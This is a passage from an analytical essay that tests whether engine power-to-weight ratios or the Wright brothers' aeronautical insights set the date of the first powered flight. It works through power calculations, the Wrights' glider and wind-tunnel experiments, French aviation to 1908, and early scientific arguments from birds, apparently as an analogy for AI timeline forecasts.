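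The graph's agreement with 1903 also depends partly on which engines people used. The Wrights flew with an engine that happened to have about the same power-to-weight ratio as a starling's muscle, but it was far from the best of its day. Langley's had a higher ratio than any other in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture.

Dividing power by the mass of the whole aircraft gives a third answer. The Flyer had about 26 watts per kilogram, Maxim's machine about 75 and Langley's about 100. *The Dominion of the Air*, an early history of aeronautics, reports Maxim's estimate that a goose carries about 150 pounds per horsepower and an albatross about 250, which is about 11 and 7 W/kg. The Flyer therefore had more than twice as much power per kilogram as a goose, and it needed the extra power because its wings and propellers wasted so much.

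### How much power the Flyer needed

We can check how close the Wrights were to the limit using the power formula for level flight, P = m g V / (η × L/D). *The Wright 1903 Engine Part 1* (Simanaitis, 2018) gives the Flyer's maximum weight as 745 pounds, so m is 338 kg. On the longest flight of 17 December 1903, Wilbur Wright covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds against a wind of about 20 miles per hour, so his airspeed, V, was about 30 miles per hour, or 13.5 metres per second. According to *Wright Engines & Props*, the propellers turned 66% of the engine's energy into thrust, so η is 0.66.

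The lift-to-drag ratio is the least certain number, and a reasonable range is 6 to 8. At 6, the formula gives

338 × 9.81 × 13.5 / (0.66 × 6) = 11,300 watts

or about 15 horsepower. At 7 the Flyer needed 13 horsepower, and at 8 a little over 11. The engine delivered 12, so the Flyer could only just fly. It had some help from staying close to the ground, where a wing causes less drag, and its propellers may have been better than 66%.

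The Wrights first calculated that they needed at least 8 horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds, which is only 66 W/kg. By the formula, 8 horsepower would have been too little for the Flyer as built. Their engine was good enough because it produced 50% more power than they had asked for.

The Wrights had not been waiting for a light enough engine to appear. Hobbs quotes a September 1901 lecture in which Wilbur told engineers that several builders had already made working motors at 9 pounds per horsepower, and that twice that weight would be light enough. Nine pounds per horsepower is about 180 W/kg, better than the engine he flew with two years later. But the brothers couldn't get an engine from the manufacturers they wrote to. Hobbs says the performance they wanted was beyond the standards of the time, and that an order for one or two engines gave a manufacturer little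 reason to try. So they designed their own, and their mechanic Charles Taylor helped them build it in a bicycle shop. They started shortly before Christmas 1902 and first ran it on 12 February 1903.

On paper, a steam-powered Flyer built ten years earlier looks borderline for a flight of a minute or so, which was all that anyone managed in 1903. At Hargrave's ratio of 19 pounds per horsepower, a 12-horsepower steam plant would have weighed about 230 pounds, 50 more than the heaviest estimate for the Wrights' engine. The extra weight would have raised the power needed by about a tenth, enough to matter for an aircraft with no margin. At Maxim's 11 pounds per horsepower, the plant would have weighed only 132 pounds, but Maxim noted that small engines weigh more for their power than large ones. Hobbs thinks steam was quite impractical for a machine of this size.

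### Maxim: enough power, on rails

Maxim's machine is more direct evidence, because he ran it at full power. It weighed nearly 8,000 pounds with three men aboard and ran along a railway track. A second pair of wooden rails, above the first, stopped it from rising more than an inch or so, so he could measure lift and thrust without flying.

In the final run of 1894, the machine reached about 40 miles per hour and pressed so hard against the upper rails that an axle bent. The machine broke free, tore up about 100 feet of track and came down when Maxim shut off the steam. He estimated the lift at 10,000 pounds or more and the thrust at about 2,000, which implies a lift-to-drag ratio of around 5. He also calculated that the propellers wasted about 150 of the 363 horsepower, so their efficiency was about 59%.

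With those figures, the formula gives 290 horsepower as the power needed to hold the machine up. Maxim had a quarter more. His estimates of lift and power are rough, but the broken track supports the conclusion that by 1894 he had an engine that could lift a crewed machine, even with poor wings and a propeller that wasted two-fifths of its power.

Maxim regarded the question of power as settled and wrote that the next problem was steering and controlling such a machine in the air. He proposed to control its pitch with a gyroscope, and he expected a low centre of gravity and upward-sloping outer wings to stop it from rolling. The sloping wings do help, but a low centre of gravity does little on its own, for the same reason that it wouldn't have saved Kokotajlo's rotor craft. Maxim never found out how well any of this worked, because he needed a much larger field and had already spent a great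 deal of money, £20,000 according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology.

The same series describes an earlier steam machine by the French engineer Clément Ader, which travelled 50 yards a few inches above the ground in 1890. It lacked adequate controls, but the hop was too short to reveal this. A larger version barely left the ground in 1897 and crashed.

### Langley: far more power per kilogram than the Wrights

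Langley's bare engine delivered roughly five to six times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights', depending on which figure for the Wright engine's weight is correct. Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, first tried to make Langley's engine as a rotary, in which the whole engine spins around its shaft, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* describes how he struggled to get enough power from it. Manly then redesigned it with fixed cylinders and finished it in December 1901, almost two years before the Wrights' first powered flight.

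Langley had planned on about 24 horsepower, and Manly's engine produced twice that. In the workshop, the propellers produced an average thrust of 450 pounds, and the aircraft weighed about 850 pounds. Propellers produce less thrust once an aircraft is moving, but even with half as much, the Aerodrome would have needed a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 4.

The surplus power was useful only if the rest of the machine was strong enough to transmit it. The engine's uneven pull overheated and twisted the propeller shafts, so Manly had to make the shafts heavier and add flywheels. In one test at about 50 horsepower, both propellers twisted off and fell to the floor.

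Manly twice tried to launch the Aerodrome from a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac. On 7 October 1903 it snagged on the launching mechanism and fell into the river, and on 8 December it collapsed in the air, as Monash University recounts. Nine days later the Wrights flew with an engine that had less than a quarter of the Aerodrome's horsepower.

Langley and Manly's memoir attributes the failures to the launches, and some evidence supports this. A steam-powered model with a similar layout had flown over half a mile in May 1896, the first time any such machine had stayed up for more than a few seconds. A quarter-size petrol model flew in August 1903. In 1907 a French pilot flew nearly 500 feet in a full-sized machine of much the same design. These flights did take place, although the Smithsonian, which published the memoir, had its own reputation to defend.

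Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft builder who was fighting the Wrights over their patents, repaired and modified the Aerodrome in 1914. With its old engine, which by then produced only about 35 horsepower, the aircraft never stayed up for more than five seconds. With a new 80-horsepower engine it flew further, but its pilots could hardly turn it.

Langley's failure shows that a light engine was not sufficient, but it is weaker evidence about which other ingredient mattered most. He probably did neglect control, as people often argue from his failure, but in 1903 the Aerodrome never flew long enough for control to become the problem. It first needed a stronger frame and a better way of taking off. Shorty expects engineers to work out such details within a few years of having the power, and Langley, who died in 1906, might have done so with more money.

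### A cyclist crosses the Channel

On 12 June 1979, the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* from England to France in 2 hours and 49 minutes. A team led by the American engineer Paul MacCready had designed it. The aircraft weighed about 32 kg and Allen about 64 kg, and together they flew at roughly 5.4 metres per second. With a propeller efficiency of 80% and a lift-to-drag ratio of about 25, both of them approximate, the formula gives

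97 × 9.81 × 5.4 / (0.80 × 25) = 260 watts

or about a third of a horsepower. A fit cyclist can keep that up for a few hours.

If Allen's whole body counts as the engine, he delivered 4 W/kg. Kokotajlo assumes that about half of a cyclist's mass is muscle, which would make it 8 W per kilogram of muscle. The *Gossamer Albatross* therefore flew on less than a tenth of the power per kilogram that a starling's muscle delivers. Dividing each term in the formula by the Flyer's value shows which terms reduced the power it needed.

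| | Wright Flyer | *Gossamer Albatross* | Reduction in power needed per kg of engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 13.5 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 2.5 times |
| Engine's share of total mass | 24% | 66% | 2.7 times |
| Propeller efficiency | 66% | 80% | 1.2 times |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 25 | 3.3 times |
| Power per kg of engine | 110 W | 4 W | 27 times |

The two largest savings apart from lift-to-drag ratio both came from an extremely light structure. A light aircraft can fly slowly, and its engine can make up most of the total mass. The Flyer had nearly the same wing area as MacCready's aircraft, but without its engine and pilot it weighed about six times as much. MacCready's team built with carbon-fibre tubes, plastic foam and a thin polyester film.

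Human-powered flight makes it easier to separate the effect of better engines from the effect of better knowledge than the first flight does. The engine is a person, and people were about as strong in 1879 as in 1979, so its power-to-weight ratio barely changed. Yet the first well-documented takeoff and flight under human power alone came in 1961, and nobody flew a demanding course that way until MacCready's previous aircraft did so in 1977. These advances came from better materials and from designers who learned how to use them, not from a better engine.

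The *Gossamer Albatross*, however, could fly only in nearly calm air and could carry only its pilot. An aircraft that can cope with ordinary wind has to be faster and stronger, which raises the threshold considerably.

### What designers could do in 1900

A defender of the engine claim can accept that the power needed depends on design. But designers in 1900 had to work with spruce, cotton, steel wire and a crude knowledge of wings, so the date depends on how much power the aircraft they could have built needed to fly.

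The formula gives a rough range for the power an engine needed per kilogram. A good team in 1900 might have built an aircraft that flew at 13 metres per second, with a propeller efficiency of 66%, a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 and half its mass in the engine. That engine would have needed to produce about 50 W/kg. A less skilled team might have built one that flew at 18 metres per second, with a propeller efficiency of 60%, a lift-to-drag ratio of 5 and a quarter of its mass in the engine, which would have needed to produce about 235 W/kg. Bird muscle can sustain 50 to 100 W/kg, which is at the low end of this range. An engineer who assumed that flight would become possible once engines matched muscle would have estimated the required power to within a factor of about four, and would more likely have guessed too low than too high.

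Similarities between birds and the Flyer help explain this agreement. Pigeons and starlings fly at about the same speed as the Flyer did, and flight muscle makes up roughly a fifth of their mass, close to the engine's share of the Flyer. The main difference is that birds lose less power to drag and propulsion, by a factor of perhaps two. An engineer in 1890 could have roughly estimated all of these quantities and corrected the threshold upwards. Such corrections would not have led the engineer to predict a flight at 4 W/kg, but nobody in 1890 needed that prediction.

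The defender also has a good explanation for the decade between Maxim's machine and the Flyer. In 1894 a rich man could commission a sufficiently light power plant for a machine the size of a house. By 1903 two brothers whose bicycle business brought in at most about $3,000 a year could make one in two months. Many more people could then afford to try, crash and try again. Cotra similarly dates computation by when a project could pay for it, so the cheap engine of 1903 is arguably a better parallel than the first light one.

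Engines also kept improving, and the extra power could make up for poor design in later aircraft. The French pilot Léon Delagrange flew 15 miles in September 1908 in a biplane with about 50 horsepower, four times as much as the Flyer had, though the aircraft was only a third heavier. It could not have taken off with the Flyer's engine. By a contemporary estimate, it needed only about 21 horsepower to move through the air, and its small propeller wasted the rest. That would make the propeller about 40% efficient, compared with 66% for the Wrights'.

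This is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view that somebody would have flown by about 1910 even without the Wrights. But it doesn't show what engines alone could have achieved, because French designers had been reading about the Wrights' gliders since 1903.

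## What the Wright brothers worked out, and how much of it came from birds

The gliders that French designers were reading about came out of several years of work in which engines played almost no part. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, began studying flight seriously in 1899 after reading a book about birds. They read earlier experimenters' published work and decided that others had largely solved the problems of strong wings and light motors, but not balance. Wilbur later testified to this, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, by the Smithsonian curator Tom Crouch. They were right about balance, but they learned from two disappointing gliders that the design of wings was still an unsolved problem too.

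### What Cayley and Lilienthal had left them

A bird's wing holds the bird up, drives it forward and helps to steer it. In 1799 the Englishman George Cayley sketched a machine that gave these jobs to different parts. A fixed, curved wing provided lift, a separate mechanism would provide thrust, and a tail with upright and horizontal surfaces kept the machine steady and steered it. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls the separation of lift from thrust revolutionary for its time because it turned inventors away from imitating birds and towards fixed wings. Cayley chose a curved wing after tests on a whirling arm, a device that swings a surface through the air in a circle.

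Cayley's layout also makes it possible to ask when engines became good enough. In a flapping machine, the wing and the propeller are the same part, so an inventor has to get both right at once. An inventor can test a fixed wing on a glider with no engine, and the power formula can have separate terms for the wing and the propeller.

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, drew more on birds. In 1889 he published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Wilbur credited him with discovering that air pushes a curved wing slightly forward as well as up, so it has less drag than a flat one. Lilienthal then built a series of gliders with roughly Cayley's layout and flew them himself, keeping his balance by swinging his body. He died after a crash in August 1896.

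In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur and Orville Wright drew two lessons from Otto Lilienthal's career. First, he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, which they said nobody would consider enough practice for riding a bicycle through a crowded street. Second, shifting the pilot's weight to keep balance would never work on a large machine, because a gust pushes harder on a bigger wing but the pilot weighs the same.

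### Twisting the wings, and the buzzards

If a gust tips an aircraft to one side, the pilot needs more lift on the low wing. The Wrights wanted to do this by turning the low wing to a steeper angle against the air and the high wing to a shallower one. Orville suggested mounting the two wings on geared shafts, but Wilbur thought the mechanism would be too heavy. In July 1899, Wilbur noticed that he could twist the ends of a small cardboard box in opposite directions while the box stayed stiff along its length. He built a kite with two five-foot wings, one above the other, braced like a bridge and controlled by four cords. When he flew it at the end of the month, it banked as he intended, though it sometimes dived very fast.

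In May 1900 Wilbur described the plan in a letter to Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had written a history of flying machines and built his own gliders. Wilbur wrote that, from watching buzzards, he believed they recovered from gusts by twisting their wingtips, and that his machine would use the same principle (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1900).

This is good evidence that birds mattered, because Wilbur wrote it nine years before the brothers' patent lawsuits gave anyone a reason to distort the story. But he wrote it ten months after flying the kite, so it doesn't prove that he observed the buzzards before then. The brothers had also read books on how animals fly. One, by James Bell Pettigrew, described the wings of birds and insects twisting like a screw, though according to *Warped Experiment* Pettigrew was mostly explaining lift and thrust.

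Orville later played down what they had learned from birds. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) reports that he could think of nothing original they had found that way. He thought that learning to fly from birds was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician", since you notice the trick only once you know what to look for. Lilienthal's career supports this view, since he based a whole book on birds and still steered by swinging his body. Most likely, birds suggested to Wilbur that a flyer could balance by setting its wings at different angles, and he noticed because he was already looking for a way to control roll. The box, which had nothing to do with birds, then gave him a way to build such a control.

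Other people had thought of twisting wings. The American John Montgomery tried it on gliders in the 1890s, and Louis Mouillard, a French writer on soaring, received an American patent in 1897 that Chanute thought covered the idea. A New York court disagreed, finding that Mouillard had meant only to turn the aircraft, by pulling down one wingtip at a time. Even so, someone would probably have discovered the general idea before long. By 1910 Chanute was quarrelling with Wilbur over who had thought of it first, but he wrote that year that the Wrights deserved immense credit for making it work in practice.

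When the Wrights watched birds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where they tested their gliders, they mostly studied soaring. Wilbur told Chanute in November 1900 that at least a hundred buzzards, eagles, ospreys and hawks lived within half a mile of the camp. In a 1919 letter reproduced by the Shapell manuscript collection, Orville wrote that attempts to copy this soaring without a motor had not been very successful. He thought a buzzard glided at no better an angle than an aeroplane.

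### Two gliders that wouldn't lift

The 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing, because the brothers couldn't get materials for the 200 they wanted. By Lilienthal's tables, a 21-mile-per-hour wind should have held it up with a pilot aboard and its wings tilted at 3 degrees. It actually took about 25 miles per hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees, which is close to the angle where a wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Wilbur had hoped to practise for hours while the glider hung in the wind like a kite, but he got about two minutes of free gliding in total. The wing-twisting worked well, and the frame caused only about half as much drag as Chanute had estimated for his own glider.

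For their 1901 glider, the Wrights nearly doubled the wing area to 308 square feet and curved the wings more deeply, like Lilienthal's. They expected the glider to carry itself and a pilot, 240 pounds in all, in a 17-mile-per-hour wind, but at the planned angle it couldn't hold up even its own 100 pounds.

The calculation behind the 240 pounds is short:

lift = k × S × V² × C

S is the wing area in square feet and V the wind speed in miles per hour. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. Its name comes from an eighteenth-century engineer, and the accepted value was 0.005. C compares the lift of the wing with the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the wind, and Lilienthal's tables gave 0.545 at 3 degrees. So the Wrights expected

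0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 = 243 pounds

and got roughly a third of that. Much of the shortfall had nothing to do with their wings. According to NASA, the brothers settled on about 0.0033 for the Smeaton coefficient, and the modern value is 0.00326. That change alone lowers the prediction to 160 pounds. Wilbur also found that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, which takes it down to about 121. He suspected at the time that Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50% too high, and correcting for that gives 81 pounds, almost exactly a third of the original figure.

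Later tests showed that Lilienthal's figures were about right for wings shaped like his, but the Wrights had applied them to wings of another shape, stacked in pairs. The correct Smeaton coefficient wasn't really new, since Albert Wells at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had measured the force on a flat plate correctly in the 1890s. But respected authorities disagreed about this force by as much as 50%, and a reader had no way to tell who was right.

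A builder could also have worked around this error without understanding it. If a wing produced too little lift, he could make it bigger or fly faster, or he could measure the lift directly, as Maxim had done with his machine on its rails. The correction was most valuable to people who had a weak engine and needed to know in advance whether it was powerful enough.

The 1901 glider also had control problems, which were harder to fix by making parts bigger. The centre of the wing's lift moves forwards when the nose rises, but Wilbur expected it to move backwards, so he planned to respond by pushing the nose up. Culick thinks this mistake is why Wilbur stalled twice on his first day of gliding. Wilbur then found that twisting the wings could turn the glider the wrong way. The wing with the steeper angle had more drag, so it slowed down, fell behind and sank.

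### The wind tunnel

Back in Dayton, the brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan blowing air through it, to measure wings for themselves. Others had used wind tunnels since 1871. According to NASA, the brothers made between 100 and 200 model wings from thin strips of steel and ran quick trials in October 1901. They then systematically measured nearly 50 of the models at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees.

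One of their two balances compared the lift of a model with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air. Both forces depend on the wind speed and the Smeaton coefficient in the same way, so their ratio depends on neither, which solved the problem they had had outdoors. The other balance measured drag.

Some results looked so odd that the brothers nearly doubted them. They measured more force on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees to the wind than on one at 45, contrary to everyone else's figures. To check, they made a weathervane with two square plates fixed 80 degrees apart. If they were right, the vane would not point straight into the wind, because the wind would push harder on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further. They expected it to settle with the plates at about 30 and 50 degrees, and it did.

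By mid-December they had the first systematic set of data suitable for designing an aircraft. Orville wrote in the 1919 letter that this laboratory work was what really made their first powered machine possible. That is believable for the Wrights' own aeroplane. It had 12 horsepower and almost no power to spare, so they needed to predict its drag before they built it, and nobody else's tables would have let them do that. A team with a stronger engine might have managed without the laboratory work.

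### The rudder

The 1902 glider used the new data and had an upright tail, which the brothers hoped would stop it from turning the wrong way. The tail was fixed at first, and it made the problem so much worse that they called the machine absolutely dangerous. They then hinged the tail and connected it to the wing-twisting control, so that it worked as a rudder and pushed the nose the right way whenever the pilot raised one wing.

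In September and October 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, several of more than 600 feet and some against a wind of 36 miles per hour. They applied for a patent on 23 March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight. The patent, titled *Flying-Machine*, covers both powered aircraft and gliders.

By the autumn of 1902 the Wrights had a good glider with good controls and lacked only an engine. This supports Kokotajlo's argument less than one might expect, because they built the engine in about two months, whereas the gliders and the wind tunnel had taken three years.

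The brothers still didn't fully understand control. When they flew circles in 1904, the machine sometimes tipped over no matter what the pilot did, and they didn't fully fix this until September 1905. Culick shows that they never properly understood stability. They had put the elevator in front of the wings, and this layout left their aeroplanes unstable in pitch. In 1904 they tried to reduce the pitching by moving the engine backwards, which made it worse, and they ended up carrying as much as 70 pounds of ballast at the front. They learned to fly the machine by practice, without a theory of why it was unstable.

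### The propeller as a rotating wing

The brothers had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that after a century of using propellers the engineers had only rules of thumb. They decided to treat each blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, so that in principle their wind-tunnel tables would give the force on it. But the blade's speed and angle depend on how fast the aircraft moves, how fast the propeller turns and how much it has already stirred the air. The brothers argued about this for months, and sometimes each ended up holding the other's original position.

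The finished propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work. The Wrights estimated that this was about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved, which puts their rivals at about 50%. On the middle estimate of its lift-to-drag ratio, the Flyer needed 13 horsepower. With 50% efficient propellers, it would have needed 17 and would not have flown on the Wrights' engine. But Langley's engine could have supplied three times that, so someone with a better engine could have done without the Wrights' insight about propellers.

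### Where each advance came from

| Advance | Birds | Earlier engineers | The Wrights' experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wing with separate thrust | A departure from birds | Cayley | None |
| Curved wing | An influence, through Lilienthal | Cayley's and Lilienthal's tests | Wind tunnel, to choose the curve |
| Roll control by twisting the wings | Probably suggested the principle | Bridge bracing, from Chanute's glider | Box, kite and gliders |
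| Corrected Smeaton coefficient | None | Source of the error | Gliders of 1900 and 1901 |
| Movable rudder | None | Cayley's tail | Gliders of 1901 and 1902 |
| Propeller theory | None | Only rules of thumb | Calculation from wind-tunnel data |

Birds contributed most at the start. They helped persuade the brothers that flight was possible and probably pointed them towards roll control. There the Wrights moved closer to birds than Cayley had, by putting part of the steering back into the wings. After 1900 nearly everything they learned came from measurements, calculation and test flights. Birds have no upright tail fin or propeller to copy, and watching them could not have corrected the Smeaton coefficient.

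Wilbur did see birds as possible evidence of how efficient a flying machine could be, which is closer to how Cotra uses brains. In a letter to Chanute in January 1905, he guessed that a machine could carry at most about 75 pounds per horsepower at 30 miles per hour. On the information he had, he saw no hope of a considerable advance in efficiency, but he added that definite proof that birds did much better would make the brothers revise their views. By the power formula, his limit means that propeller efficiency multiplied by lift-to-drag ratio could reach only about 6. The *Gossamer Albatross* later reached about 20. A good measurement of birds might have shown him that greater efficiency was possible, but not how to achieve it.

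### The French, from 1906 to 1908

Kokotajlo claims that insight decided who flew first and engines decided roughly when. If he is right, somebody else would have flown soon afterwards if the Wrights had not. Culick, who greatly admires the Wrights, thinks somebody certainly would have. Progress in Europe before 1908 is a partial test of how soon, because the Wrights had not yet flown in Europe and most French aviators didn't believe the reports of their powered machines.

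Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres in November 1906 in a machine based on box kites. The next year the brothers Gabriel and Charles Voisin built a biplane for Henri Farman, an Englishman living in France. It had a 50-horsepower engine and no way of controlling roll. Farman learned to fly it by trial and error. He managed 30 to 50 metres, then 100 to 120, and worked out that he should raise the tail and gather speed before lifting off. On 26 October 1907 he flew 770 metres. Early French Flight (2017), a history blog, reports that he credited his success less to the aircraft's form than to many methodical trials and the changes that came out of them.

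This is close to Moravec's recommendation to start with plenty of power and refine later. It also shows that an aeroplane could fly without roll control if it had a strong engine, calm air and a box-like shape that tended to keep it level. But such an aeroplane couldn't turn well. In January 1908 Farman won a prize for the first full circuit in Europe, but he steered with the rudder and elevator, making what *A Turn for the Purse* calls wide, flat turns. Cayley had expected aeroplanes to steer this way, like boats.

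Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August 1908, banking steeply into his turns. The aviator Louis Blériot said that Wright "has us all in his hands", according to *He Flies*. Over the following months Wilbur made more than a hundred flights, one of them over two hours long, and carried passengers on about sixty. French designers had mainly wanted ailerons, hinged surfaces that do the same job as twisting the wings, for keeping an aircraft level. They now increasingly used them to bank it into a turn.

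| What they achieved | Wrights | Europeans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying up for about a minute | December 1903 | November 1907 | 4 years |
| Flying a full circle | September 1904 | January 1908 | Just over 3 years |
| Staying up for half an hour | October 1905 | September 1908 | 3 years |
| Full control in banked turns | October 1905 | 1909 | About 4 years |

The 1909 date comes from American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, in which a European historian argues that nobody came close to matching the Wrights before then, and that others did so only by following their example.

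### How many years the Wrights' knowledge was worth

The French knew a fair amount about the Wrights' work, so the gaps are not a clean measure. Chanute lectured in Paris in the spring of 1903, showed photographs of the gliders and briefly described the wing-twisting. French interest in aeroplanes, which had nearly died out, revived at once. In 1904 Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried to copy the Wright glider. He thought twisting would weaken the wings, so he fitted separate movable surfaces instead, and Callander traces later ailerons back to these.

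The French got little practical use out of what they heard about the Wrights. Chanute (1905) told Wilbur with some amusement that the French had first promised to improve on American practice without copying it slavishly, then tried and decided that the Wrights were liars. The Voisins took their wings from Chanute's designs and their tails from the box kites of Lawrence Hargrave, the Australian who built the light steam engine. Farman's flights are therefore fairly good evidence of what people could do without the Wrights' methods of control, but poor evidence of when the French would otherwise have started, because news of the Wrights prompted them to try.

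Any correction for this is a guess. If news of the Wrights' work brought the French effort forward by two or three years, somebody would still have flown in a straight line by about 1910 without them, and their knowledge put them three to seven years ahead. Controlled flight might have taken longer. Blériot had fitted ailerons that played some part in turning before Wilbur flew in France, which suggests that the French would have managed it fairly soon, but even those ailerons probably owed something to Chanute's lecture. A date between 1910 and 1915 seems reasonable for controlled flight, five to ten years after the Wrights achieved it.

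Kokotajlo claims to date flight only to the decade, so a delay of this size does little harm to his argument. But even without the Wrights, the French would have had Cayley's fixed wing, Lilienthal's example, Hargrave's kites and Chanute's biplane. The comparison therefore measures how much the last few insights helped people who already had all the earlier ones, and a 50-horsepower engine would have been much less useful to someone still trying to fly by flapping.

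Better knowledge could also have led to powered flight sooner. The Wrights learned from kites, gliders, scraps of steel and a wind tunnel, a type of device that was already 30 years old, and they could afford the work as a hobby. Someone could have done the same work in the 1880s and had a controllable glider ready by the time of Hargrave's and Maxim's steam engines, which may have been just good enough for a short flight. Perhaps nobody did because few people wanted to spend years on gliders before a suitable engine was in sight. If so, progress in engines also affected when people acquired the knowledge. Lilienthal doesn't fit this explanation well, since he spent five years gliding without waiting for an engine.

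## What people argued from birds before 1903

Scientific opinion may also have discouraged people from trying to build aircraft. In the decades before the Wrights flew, several respected scientists argued in print that nobody would ever build a useful flying machine, and some of them based the argument on birds.

### The heaviest bird

Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, published an article on flying machines in Popular Science Monthly in November 1888. His argument had three steps:

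1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, although evolution has had every chance to produce one.
2. Animals are better machines than engineers can hope to build, so a flying machine can't weigh more than 50 pounds either.
3. With its engine, fuel and driver, a flying machine must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.

LeConte concluded that such a machine was physically impossible. He was about right about its weight, since the Wright Flyer weighed 745 pounds with its pilot. The 50-pound limit also fits living birds, though palaeontologists now think the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles of the dinosaur age, weighed several hundred pounds.

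He wrongly applied the animals' limit to machines. Engineers did worse than nature in some ways, but a heavy, inefficient machine can still fly if its engine is powerful enough.

Mather, in *Flying-Machines* (1885), had rejected this step in the same magazine three years earlier. He doubted that nature always provides the most efficient apparatus. A ship's screw was "vastly more efficient" than anything a fish has, so he saw no more reason to copy a bird's wing than a fish's tail. Biologists now think the best swimming animals are about as efficient as good propellers, so his example was poor, but he was right that an animal's limits needn't apply to a machine.

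### Doubling the bird

LeConte based his limit on observation. The way weight and wing area change with size also gives a physical reason to expect one.

Take a bird that weighs 1 kg, has 0.1 square metres of wing and flies at 14 metres per second. Now double every length. The volume, and so the weight, rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), but the wing area rises only fourfold (2 × 2). Each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. By the power formula, the power needed per kilogram rises in proportion to speed if the lift-to-drag ratio stays the same, so each kilogram of muscle must deliver 1.4 times as much power. Repeating the doubling gives this:

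| Length | Weight (kg) | Wing area (m²) | Speed (m/s) | Power needed per kg, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 times | 8 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 64 | 1.6 | 28 | 2 |
| 8 times | 512 | 6.4 | 40 | 2.8 |

In 1873 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that the total power needed to fly rises as length to the power 3.5, while muscle grows only as length cubed. He thought the great vultures were probably near the largest size that muscle could keep in the air, and that people were therefore unlikely ever to lift themselves with wings driven by their own muscles.

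This claim was about muscle power, not engines. It held up for 88 years, until the first well-documented human-powered flight in 1961. The Lilienthal Museum still describes human chest muscles as far too weak to flap wings as a bird does, and the aircraft that succeeded use the pilot's legs. Helmholtz's calculation failed because it assumed that a larger flyer has the same shape as a smaller one. Human-powered aircraft instead have enormous, very light wings that let them fly slowly.

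Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the best-known American scientists of his time, used the same scaling against flying machines in general. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he imagined two machines identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, and he expected its engine to have more than four times the power but less than eight. He concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He also cited the condor, the largest flyer he knew of, which was said to have trouble flying after a big meal.

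Newcomb left out speed. Seven years earlier, Chanute (1894) had pointed out in the conclusion of *Progress in Flying Machines* that a small wing moving fast can carry as much as a large one moving slowly. By his figures, a swallow has 3.62 square feet of wing per pound and can stay up at 23 miles per hour, while a duck has only 0.44 and needs 66. If larger birds can fly faster, the power they need per kilogram rises only slowly with size. The 512 kg bird in the table, which is heavier than the Flyer, needs less than three times as much power per kilogram as the 1 kg bird.

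The Wrights avoided even that penalty because the Flyer did not have the proportions of an enlarged bird. It had about 0.68 square feet of wing per pound, more than Chanute's duck, although it weighed a few hundred times as much. Maxim had also found that small engines weighed more for their power than large ones, so Newcomb's guess about engines was wrong too, at least in the range that mattered.

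Newcomb accepted that a better material would change the prospects for flight. He wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about 2.5 kg per square metre. The cloth and wood glider that the Wrights tested in 1901 weighed about 1.6 kg per square metre of wing, frame included. Their powered Flyer was heavier, at about 4 kg per square metre without its engine and pilot, but it still flew. Newcomb seems to have pictured a wing as a solid sheet, which is impossibly heavy if it has to be stiff, whereas the Wrights stiffened their wings with struts and wires. He also thought that a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird" if its engine stopped, although Lilienthal had been gliding without an engine until five years earlier.

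Newcomb repeated the scaling argument in the weekly magazine The Independent, according to a newspaper summary headed *The Prospects for Flying*. His article appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, and *They Wouldn't Believe* gives his authority as one reason so few Americans believed the reports of their flight. He later called his case against long-distance flight a demonstration. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted that description against him in 1911, after a pilot had flown between the two cities.

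### A wait of a million years

The New York Times published an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's aircraft first fell into the Potomac. The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*. The editorial's anonymous writer supposed that evolution would need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flyer, or ten thousand years if the bird started with no wings. From this, the writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years.

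The writer was mocking Langley and may not have meant the numbers seriously. But the calculation has a definite form:

years evolution needed × 1,000 = years engineers will need

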